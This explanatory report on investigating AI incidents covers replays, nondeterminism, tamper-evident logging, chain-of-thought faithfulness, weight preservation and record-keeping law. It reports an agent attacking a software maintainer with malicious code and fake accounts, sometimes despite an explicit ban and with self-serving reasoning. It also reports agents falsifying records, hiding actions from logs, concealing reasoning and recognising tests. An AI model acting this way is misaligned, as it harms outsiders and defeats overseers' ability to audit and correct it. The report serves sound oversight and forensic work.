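In the case of the deleted booking database, the log suggests that a wrong guide misled the agent. An assessor could test this by replaying the system, which means running it again on the original or altered inputs. If the agent deletes the database in most runs with the wrong guide and in none with a corrected one, the guide probably caused the deletion. If it deletes the database with either guide, something else is at fault. The log can't settle this because one run doesn't show how often the agent would do the same thing or what would have stopped it.

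### What has to survive

A fair replay needs:

- the weights of the exact model version
- the inference settings, such as the temperature, the random seed and the reasoning effort, and the software and type of chip that ran the model
- the system prompt, and all the other text the model had received by the point where the replay starts
- the scaffold, including its filters and its method of shortening long sessions
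- the tools, in the same versions and with the same permissions
- a copy of the environment, meaning the files, databases and websites the agent could reach

The agent's environment is usually the hardest part to keep, because nobody can return the public internet to an earlier state. Logged tool responses can replace it until the agent runs a command that it didn't run originally. Someone then has to make up a response. Investigators often have another AI model do this, which also makes the replay safe because the agent's commands never reach a real system. However, the agent may notice that the responses are invented.

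### Why the same input gives different outputs

A perfectly preserved system may still give different answers to the same input, and random sampling is only part of the reason. Answers often vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most likely next fragment of text and so should give the same answer every time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why a model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero. The company gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

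The answers differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. It calculates 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but a model's output depends on an enormous number of additions, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely text fragments the model picks. The rest of the answer can then differ too, because each fragment depends on the ones before it.

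The order of the additions changes with the number of requests a server is handling. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and they divide up the arithmetic differently for small and large batches to run faster. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the user can't see and an ordinary transcript doesn't record.

Thinking Machines rewrote the operations so that the order of calculation stays the same whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, though the team had not tried hard to speed up the new code.

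With this fix, a developer could reproduce an old answer exactly, provided it had also kept the same software and type of chip. An assessor could then check that a logged answer came from the logged input. Many providers would probably not accept the slowdown for all their traffic, but it seems reasonable in safety tests. An exact repeat doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs, so an assessor also needs many runs in which the output can vary.

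### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs. The chance that one run doesn't show it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* independent runs shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

If *p* is 1%, the formula gives 298.07, so the assessor needs 299 runs. For rare behaviour, a good shortcut is to divide 3 by *p*.

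| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 21% | 13 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 21% comes from AISI's July 2026 incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%.

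If the behaviour does not appear in 299 replays, the assessor can conclude that it probably occurs in fewer than 1% of runs under those conditions. But a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs would have only a 3% chance of appearing in 299 replays, and a system that handles a million requests a day would produce it about 100 times daily.

A failed replay also doesn't show that the log is wrong or that the incident never happened. The original run may have been unusual, or the replay may differ from it in an important way. The Therac-25's manufacturer, for example, couldn't reproduce a real fault. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that this uncertainty can give someone responsible for harm a plausible way to deny it. A developer that cites a failed replay in its defence should therefore have to say how many runs it made and what it changed.

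### What AISI's replays showed

During the July incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The agent referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". UK AISI could not yet say in its August report how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tried to find out by replaying the session. AISI started from the summary the scaffold wrote when it compacted the session, at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. It prepared 16 edits to this summary, adding or removing information to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. It then either let the model continue for up to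 50 turns with simulated tool responses or asked it directly about the maintainer. AISI ran each of ten models 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16, for a total of 225 runs per model.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but with all 16 edits it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. This result would be unlikely if the true rate of continuing were below about 89%, so the edits could have had at most a small effect on whether it continued.

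An explicit ban had a much larger effect. When the team added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs. Three attacks despite a direct instruction are still alarming. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such an instruction would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where it might have worked better.

These results are evidence against the simplest explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues think it more likely that the model's reasoning favoured whichever conclusion let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad reasons for saying the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such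 files too. It also called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. Another AI model judged that the tool responses were evidence against this claim in 18 of 25 runs and supported it in only one.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded this kind of reasoning because it helped the model complete tasks. They couldn't test the idea because they lacked information about the training.

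The replay differed from the incident in two ways. The original summary described real people as "personas", and the team replaced such misleading wording in every experiment, including the runs with no other edits. Mythos 5 still kept attacking, so the wording was evidently not necessary for the attack. The replays also started very late in the original run, so they tested whether the model would stop an attack already under way and could not show how often it would begin one.

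The replays probably also explained why the summary of the model's reasoning in the original transcript contained a refusal to continue, even though the attack went on. Similar refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of the replays that used summarised reasoning, depending on the model. The team believes they came from a separate model that writes the summaries. An assessor with only the summary might have thought that Mythos 5 itself had objected.

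### When the model recognises a test

Claude Opus 5.5 did not continue the attack in any of its 225 runs, which suggests that it would do so less than about 1.3% of the time, averaged over the different versions of the summary. But its reasoning showed more awareness that it might be taking an alignment test, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. A replay in which such a model doesn't attack is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of runs would normally provide.

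An assessor can also make the opposite mistake if a model attacks in a replay because it has correctly recognised that nothing there is real. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. In a broader test, 89% of its runs included reasoning that the tool responses were fabricated. Only 9% of the examined Mythos 5 incident replays included reasoning about that possibility, so that model's results are easier to interpret.

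The broader test, which used 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether models would attack outsiders, gives a good reason to preserve the exact version of a model. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in one run out of 300. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, an assessor would need four runs with Mythos 5 but nearly 900 with Mythos 5.1. An assessor who had only the newer version might easily conclude that the first report had exaggerated.

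AISI also had better access than most outsiders would. It could switch off the safeguards that block hacking requests and read the models' full chains of thought. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers from each organisation could analyse the unredacted transcripts. Someone using the public version of Mythos 5 might have seen only a refusal from a safeguard, which would reveal little about the model itself.

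### Who can reach the evidence, and what disappears first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the assessor can access. A developer examining its own system usually has white-box access, which covers the weights, the training data and the process that produced them. A deployer typically has grey-box access, which covers the logs, prompts, tool calls and stored documents, but not the weights or training data. A regulator called in afterwards may have only black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and their timing.

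An assessor's access limits what they can replay. With the weights, an assessor can run the original version and compare it with others. A deployer can rerun the parts it controls, but often only with whichever model the provider currently offers. With black-box access, an assessor can query the public product or study a surrogate, a model built to imitate it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real cases don't fit neatly into these levels of access. AISI, for instance, could run Mythos 5 under unusually open conditions but knew little about its training.

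Investigators of ordinary computers collect the evidence that disappears fastest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar "order of volatility" for AI systems.

| Evidence, from most to least volatile | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The model's calculations in the chips' memory | Later work overwrites them, often within the same request |
| The full text assembled for the model | It usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it |
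| Network traffic and tool calls in transit | They survive only if someone is capturing them at the time |
| The memory of the computer that runs the scaffold | Investigators can copy it in principle, but lack good tools for reading it |
| Logs of requests and responses | They usually survive if logging was on |
| The documents the system searches | They survive but change as people edit them |
| Records of an agent's actions, and its own notes | They survive if the scaffold saves them |
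| Weights and checkpoints | They are stable, but only their holder can examine them |
| Training data and its history | They are the most stable, but usually stay with the developer |

In the first hours after an incident, a deployer should save the assembled text, the logs and the current documents before arguing with the provider about weights. It should also ask the provider early to preserve the version in use.

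The table's order reflects only how quickly evidence disappears in normal operation. A company can also delete weights or training data on purpose, so even the evidence at the bottom is safe only while its holder chooses to keep it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that the evidence that best explains an incident's cause is often the hardest for the first victim to reach. That is true when the cause is poisoned training data, but it seems less true of cases like the PocketOS deletion, where the text the model received and the token's permissions would probably explain most of what happened. They also say that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a collection of real investigations.

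Assessors without the weights also can't tell whether the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm. A provider may update a model, or send requests to different models without saying so. A version name in a log helps, but the assessor has to trust that the provider recorded it correctly. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to offer "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings, documents and serving conditions behind it.

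### Keeping the weights

A large model's weights are fairly easy to store. Qwen3-235B has 235 billion of them. At the common size of two bytes each, they take up 470 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A model ten times as large would need 4.7 terabytes, and 100 checkpoints from its training would need 470 terabytes. Storing them would still be a small expense for a company that could afford to train the model.

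Keeping a model available to the public costs much more than storing it. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. But an assessor may need an old model for only a few days, so the developer can keep it in storage and load it when someone asks.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. It called this a small and low-cost first step. Anthropic had reasons beyond investigations. Its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring models, along with the loss to users and risks to safety and to the models' possible welfare.

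The commitment is valuable, but it doesn't guarantee that outsiders can run a replay. Anthropic says it has historically deprecated most models about a year after release, and deprecation is the step before retirement. Anthropic retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but made an exception to keep it available. The Decoder reports that the company has made no similar commitment for later models. An assessor who starts work two years after an incident may therefore need the developer's help even to prompt the old model.

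The phrase "significant internal use" is also ambiguous. An experimental model that a few researchers test for a week might not qualify, but it can still cause an incident. The safest rule would be to preserve any model involved in a suspected incident, however little the company used it.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, points out that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts only as long as the company. He suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes and it isn't yet safe to release them. Anyone can keep a copy of weights that are already public, so running those models again depends much less on the developer's survival.

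Security is the main objection to keeping or sharing a dangerous model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and AISI's tests show how Mythos 5 can behave when those are off. Each extra copy is another target for theft. Deleting the weights would remove the risk, but then nobody could test the original model again.

This objection applies much more to sharing weights than to keeping them. A developer can encrypt the weights and store them on a machine with no network connection. OpenAI encrypted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If it has kept the weights and the key, investigators could still run the replays that METR could not. They could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, instead of getting their own copy, as long as they could choose the tests and see all the results. But they would have to trust that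 the developer had loaded the right model.

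## How can an assessor tell that records are complete and unaltered?

Relying on a developer's logs requires as much trust as replaying its model. Someone may have changed an entry after the incident, or the system may never have recorded an important event. Even an unaltered entry can be misleading. Cryptography is effective for detecting changed entries, but it does little to reveal missing events and nothing to reveal misleading entries.

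### Detecting a changed entry

A tamper-evident log lets others detect any later change. Most designs rely on a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different files that share one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces hashes of 32 bytes.

In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, write the rule as:

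*Cₙ = H(Cₙ₋₁ ‖ Xₙ)*

Here Xₙ is the new entry, Cₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two together, and H is the hash function.

In a toy version that is easy to follow by hand, we multiply the previous hash by 7, add the number in the new entry and keep the last two digits. The log below simplifies the one for the deleted booking database. Suppose someone later changes employee 118 to employee 125 to blame a colleague.

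| Entry | Calculation | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by employee 118 | 7 × 0 + 118 = 118 | 18 | 25 |
| Delete volume 71 | 7 × 18 + 71 = 197 | 97 | 46 |
| Tool returns code 40 | 7 × 97 + 40 = 719 | 19 | 62 |

The change alters every later hash, so anyone who noted the original final hash, 19, can detect it. The toy function is easy to defeat because employee 218 would give the same hashes as employee 118. Finding such a match for SHA-256 is not feasible today, but may become so. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that an older function, SHA-1, was a reasonable choice in 1995 and that researchers had broken it by 2017. A developer that keeps logs for decades should therefore hash them again with a newer function before the old one is broken.

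Checking an old entry in a hash chain is slow because the assessor has to work through every later entry to reach the final hash. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four, then two, and finally a single top hash. To check entry 3, an assessor hashes it and needs only three more hashes:

1. The hash of entry 4, to calculate the hash for entries 3 and 4.
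2. The hash for entries 1 and 2, to calculate the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. The hash for entries 5 to 8, to calculate the top hash.

If the result matches the top hash that the assessor already holds, entry 3 is unaltered.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this check. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, checking one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the size of the proof at 800 MB with a hash chain and 3 KB with their tree. The assessor also doesn't have to see the other entries, which may contain other customers' data.

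### Why someone else should hold the top hash

A person with full control of a log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, which leaves the log consistent. A dishonest developer could also keep two versions and show them to different assessors. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes, still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it alone.

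The usual remedy is to send the top hash regularly to outside witnesses. A witness checks that the latest version of the log still contains everything in the version it last saw, then signs the new top hash. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one trustworthy witness is enough to show that nobody has removed or changed earlier entries, but it takes several to show that everyone is seeing the same log. Witnesses do not examine the entries' contents, so a developer does not have to show them its transcripts.

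Someone still has to compare the log with the signed hashes to detect changes. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, likens an unmonitored log to a backup that nobody restores. Crosby and Wallach argue that every published hash must have some chance of being checked, because an operator who knows that nobody will compare two hashes can rewrite the entries between them without being caught.

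*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these protections by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 agent actions. A hash chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the very end of the log because no later entry depended on the changed one. Adding Merkle trees whose hashes were fixed before the tampering exposed these too. Only hashes published outside the system exposed a false second version of the log.

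The protection added little time or storage. Recording an event took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes, compared with 20 millionths of a second and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. For every 100 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues published one hash on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They acknowledge that a timestamping service or an ordinary witnessed log may be simpler if the parties agree beforehand whom to trust. A developer and a government AI institute could easily make such an agreement, so a blockchain seems unnecessary for most AI records.

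Speed is also becoming less of an obstacle. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that performs two to ten times better than earlier ones in realistic use and loses almost no data.

Hashes can reveal that an entry was deleted but cannot restore it. Write-once storage can prevent the loss, because data written to it cannot be changed or deleted for a set period. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider this storage combined with a hash chain sufficient for a company's internal audits. But the storage's security depends on the equipment working as promised, and an administrator with physical access may be able to bypass it. An outside assessor should therefore want witnessed hashes as well.

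Neither protection makes new entries trustworthy once an attacker controls the machine that writes them. The attacker can also alter entries written since the last published hash without detection. If OpenAI had sent a hash of each agent message off the server as the message arrived, METR could have checked whether any messages from before the agents gained administrator access to the server had been altered.

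### Events that nobody logged

Hashes can't reveal an event that was never logged. Suppose the software in the toy example had failed to record the employee's approval. The chain would start with the deletion, which gives 71, and the tool's response would then give 7 × 71 + 40 = 537, whose last two digits are 37. This shorter log is as consistent as the full one, and a witness would have no reason to refuse to sign its final hash. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the approval would never have received a number. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness.

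Developers can reduce this risk by recording events somewhere the agent cannot reach. An agent may be able to bypass a log on its own computer, but a gateway that carries all its network traffic is harder to avoid. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is voluntary US government guidance, recommends such a monitored gateway. It also tells developers to look for ways agents could run a model without monitoring, and to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Agents could exploit a misconfigured gateway too. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on secure hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it has loaded, though they have not built this.

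Assessors can also compare the number of model requests recorded by independent systems. The scaffold, the billing system and the servers that run the model should each have a count. If the scaffold logged 9,940 requests and the servers logged 10,000, at least 60 are missing from the scaffold's log. Comparing the request identifiers in the two logs would show which ones.

Two incomplete logs can even give a rough idea of how much is missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake:

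*estimated total = events in log A × events in log B / events in both*

If log A has 900 events, log B has 800, and 720 appear in both, the estimated total is 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000. The two logs together contain 980 different events, so about 20 are probably missing from both. The estimate assumes that events missing from one log are no more likely than the rest to be missing from the second. An agent that hides an action will often hide it from both logs, in which case more events are missing than the estimate suggests.

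Logs kept by another party are often the best check, as Hugging Face's were for OpenAI, because neither the developer nor its agent controls them. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose linking such records in advance. When one organisation's agent gives a task to another's, the second agent's log would store a hash of the request. If the first organisation later cannot produce a matching entry, an assessor knows that it has lost or withheld something.

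An assessor also needs to distinguish a period with no events from one when logging was off. Valsorda's server publishes a signed hash once a day even when it has no new entries, and an agent's logging system could do the same every minute. A missing hash would then reveal an interruption, but this method would not detect selected events being left out while logging continued.

### Is a chain of thought evidence of why a model acted?

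METR found small-scale falsifications by OpenAI's agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A tamper-evident log would have preserved these falsifications without detecting them, so an assessor should check important actions against the records of the systems that carried them out.

A model's reasons are harder to check because no outside system records them. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

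METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found that when hints were too complicated for models to use without writing out the steps, the chains of thought nearly always revealed that the models had used them. This suggests that assessors can rely more on written reasoning when the task is hard.

Records of a model's visible reasoning are less reassuring now. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models' ability to reason without writing down their steps rises closely with improvements in pretraining, so the problem will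 probably grow as models improve. The institute adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

A chain of thought may conceal a model's real reasons, so an assessor should check it against other evidence. It is fairly good evidence when it sets out a plan that the independently logged actions then follow. It is weaker when the model is excusing its behaviour, as Anthropic learned when it relied too heavily on its models' statements that the internet was simulated. A text that mentions no bad motive proves very little about whether the model had one. Where possible, an assessor should replay the episode with the supposed reason changed and see whether the behaviour changes too.

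Bindschaedler and colleagues leave chains of thought out of their recorder. They argue that the format varies between models, that the text raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that providers' contracts may forbid logging it. These are good reasons to restrict who can read the reasoning, but they don't justify a developer discarding its own copy. A developer could encrypt the text, store it separately and put only its hash in the log.

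### Proving what went into a model

An assessor may also want to check a developer's claim about training, such as that it never used a particular set of documents. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proposes a hash chain for this. After each training step, the developer would hash the new weights together with the previous hash and a hash of the data used in that step.

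The proposal's test used ten simulated steps with a small model. Changing the weights slightly at step 3 changed all eight hashes from that step onwards, as it would with any sound hash function. The chain can show that a developer has not changed its account of the training since publishing the hashes. The test does not address the harder problem of whether that account was true in the first place. A developer could record harmless data while training on something else. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes of weights after every step would also be slow, so large developers would probably do it only at checkpoints.

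An assessor can catch a false account of a training run by repeating part of the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed that developers save checkpoints and the order of the data so that an assessor can rerun selected stretches and compare the weights. If a training run cost $100 million, repeating 1% of it would cost roughly $1 million. The assessor would also need the data and suitable chips. Because of rounding differences, the weights may not match exactly, so the assessor has to accept small discrepancies. Later researchers showed that a cheat could exploit this allowance.

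A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, which others can check without repeating the calculation or seeing its inputs. The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce one. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per training step for a model with 10 million weights, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. Qwen3-235B has 23,500 times as many weights. Newer methods may be faster, but they would have to be enormously faster to cover the whole training of a model that size.

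Signed provenance requires far fewer resources. A developer signs a statement with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators with full access hash and sign the weights and datasets, and record which earlier models a model came from. Where that record is missing, they point to fingerprinting methods that test whether one model derives from another.

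A signature makes a statement hard for the developer to disown later, which could matter in court, but it does not make the statement true. A developer can sign a false list of training data. A signed hash of the weights is more directly useful, because an assessor on the developer's premises could hash the stored file and compare the two hashes to confirm that it is the model the developer signed.

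This still would not prove which weights produced a particular answer months earlier. That would require model version attestation, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as an unsolved problem. Developers can already publish signed hashes of their weights, and should do so when they release or first use a model, because a hash first published after an incident shows only which file the developer had by then.

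## What does the law require developers to keep?

Developers that hash their logs or preserve old weights mostly do so by choice. The European Union has the most detailed law on AI records, but its logging rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Three American states require developers to report serious incidents, and US federal agencies have published voluntary guidance.

### Logs and documents for high-risk systems in the EU

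The EU AI Act of 2024 puts most of its record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The recruitment tool that Punzi and colleagues studied is high-risk, but the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database almost certainly isn't. So the Act's logging rules would not have covered the agent even if they had been in force.

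Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks the system poses and substantial changes to it, and let the developer and deployer monitor it in use. The article doesn't list the specific data to log for most systems, a point also made by the appliedAI Institute, which publishes guidance for engineers.

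The exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a police watchlist. These logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. After a wrongful arrest, an assessor could retrieve the image and find out who had confirmed the match. But if the system failed to recognise a wanted person, these requirements would not cover the image. They also don't cover the software version.

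*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The invented booking log, for instance, shows that employee 118 approved the deletion, but not whether the company expected that employee to check the guide first. Article 12 is worded generally and probably doesn't require this much detail, but an assessor would certainly want it.

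Companies would normally look to a technical standard for the details. In 2025, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached the draft stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. After the Act's 2026 amendments, the law firm White & Case wrote that many of the standards that companies need in order to comply were still in development.

Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the developer must write before the system goes on the market and then keep up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, and much of the list would help to explain a system's behaviour:

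- the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is meant to optimise
- where the training data came from, and how the developer selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the test procedures, with test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- changes to the system over its lifetime

Annex IV of the EU AI Act mostly requires descriptions. It does not require the developer to keep the training data itself, intermediate checkpoints or transcripts from training. The signed test reports it requires could help show who knew what before release, but a signature does not prove that a record is true. At Boeing's factory, for example, a mechanic and an inspector signed records saying that rivets had been replaced when they had not.

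Developers must keep documents for much longer than logs. Article 18, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires a developer to keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and any decisions by outside certifiers available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Articles 19 and 26 require developers and deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. A rejected job applicant who sues after a year might therefore obtain a full description of the screening tool but no logs showing how it handled the application.

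### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, postponing the duties in Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 without changing their wording. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date for the first group was 2 August 2026.

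The amendments also let smaller companies provide the Annex IV information in a simplified form. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that parts of the Act, possibly including the logging requirements, need not apply.

The amended Article 25 may also help companies such as the recruitment tool's developer, which is responsible for its product's compliance but may need information that only the model's supplier has. The two companies must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide. How well this works will depend on the contracts, and a small recruitment firm has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

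### General-purpose models and incident reports

The postponement does not affect the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, because those duties are in a different chapter of the Act. They have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market at that point.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document a model's training, testing and evaluation, and to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, including the model's architecture, how it was trained, what it is designed to optimise, and where its data came from and how they were filtered. If a model may pose "systemic risk", the documentation must also include the developer's evaluation methods and results. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than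 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 55 also requires developers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents.

This documentation would have helped only a little in explaining GPT-4o's sycophancy. The AI Office might have learned from it that OpenAI used people's ratings as a reward, but it would not have included the checkpoints needed to test whether that reward caused the sycophancy. Since the Act requires developers to keep the documentation up to date, they could also lose old descriptions by replacing them with new ones.

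The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice partly solves this. Developers may sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, and signatories agree to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model's release. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must send an initial report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and signatories must keep the related documentation for at least five years. However, under the Code, developers decide which transcripts they need to support their account.

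Article 73 separately requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is the closest the Act comes to an order to preserve evidence. But the restriction covers changes made during the developer's investigation, and it seems unlikely to prevent the scheduled deletion of old logs.

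| Duty | Minimum retention | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (Articles 11 and 18) | Ten years after the system goes on the market | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Automatic logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Six months | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (Article 53) | Ten years after release, under the Code | Now |
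| Incident records for models with systemic risk (Article 55) | Five years, under the Code | Now |
| Incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | None stated | In practice, probably once the high-risk rules start |

The last date is uncertain because Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter. But that chapter defines high-risk systems, so Article 73 has little to apply to until the chapter takes effect.

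### What three American states require

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with very large amounts of computing power. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) describes what the three laws have in common, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that all three define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically.

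| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | The same incidents, within 72 hours | The same incidents |
| Documented | A public safety framework, from the largest developers | The same | The same |
| Retained | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years; no rule on incident evidence | No rule on incident evidence | No rule on incident evidence |
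| Audited | No requirement | No requirement | Every year, by an independent auditor |

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill with a much stronger rule. It would have required large developers to record their safety tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and to keep these records for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The records would have covered many of the settings that Reuel and colleagues found missing from published results. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. Those amendments appear to have removed the record-keeping requirement. The amended Act takes effect in January 2027.

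LaRoche argues that these laws require developers to report an incident but not to keep any particular evidence, and that they don't specify what investigation should follow. This is a serious gap. Anthropic was able to correct its mistaken July account of its own incidents because it had kept the transcripts, but the state laws would have allowed it to submit that account and then delete them.

Illinois's audit requirement may help indirectly, because auditors need evidence to examine. An auditor who asks for last spring's test transcripts and finds they no longer exist can at least report that. But if the law doesn't say what the developer should have kept, the auditor may find it hard to call the missing transcripts a violation.

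*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that the law specify what data frontier developers must preserve. It also recommends reports of near misses, independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, and trials of legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. The recommendation on preserving data probably matters most, because an investigator who arrives after the logs are gone can do little more than interview staff.

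### Federal guidance on evidence

The US government now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official documents, following an executive order of September 2026. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October use the term, although they apply to AI agents that already exist. The ten practices are grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

Practice 5, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", opens the response stage, just before the practice on shutting down unwanted activity. It makes sense to plan the two together because stopping an agent can destroy whatever was in its computer's memory. Nobody should let an attack continue just to get a better recording, so the developer needs a very fast way to copy the evidence.

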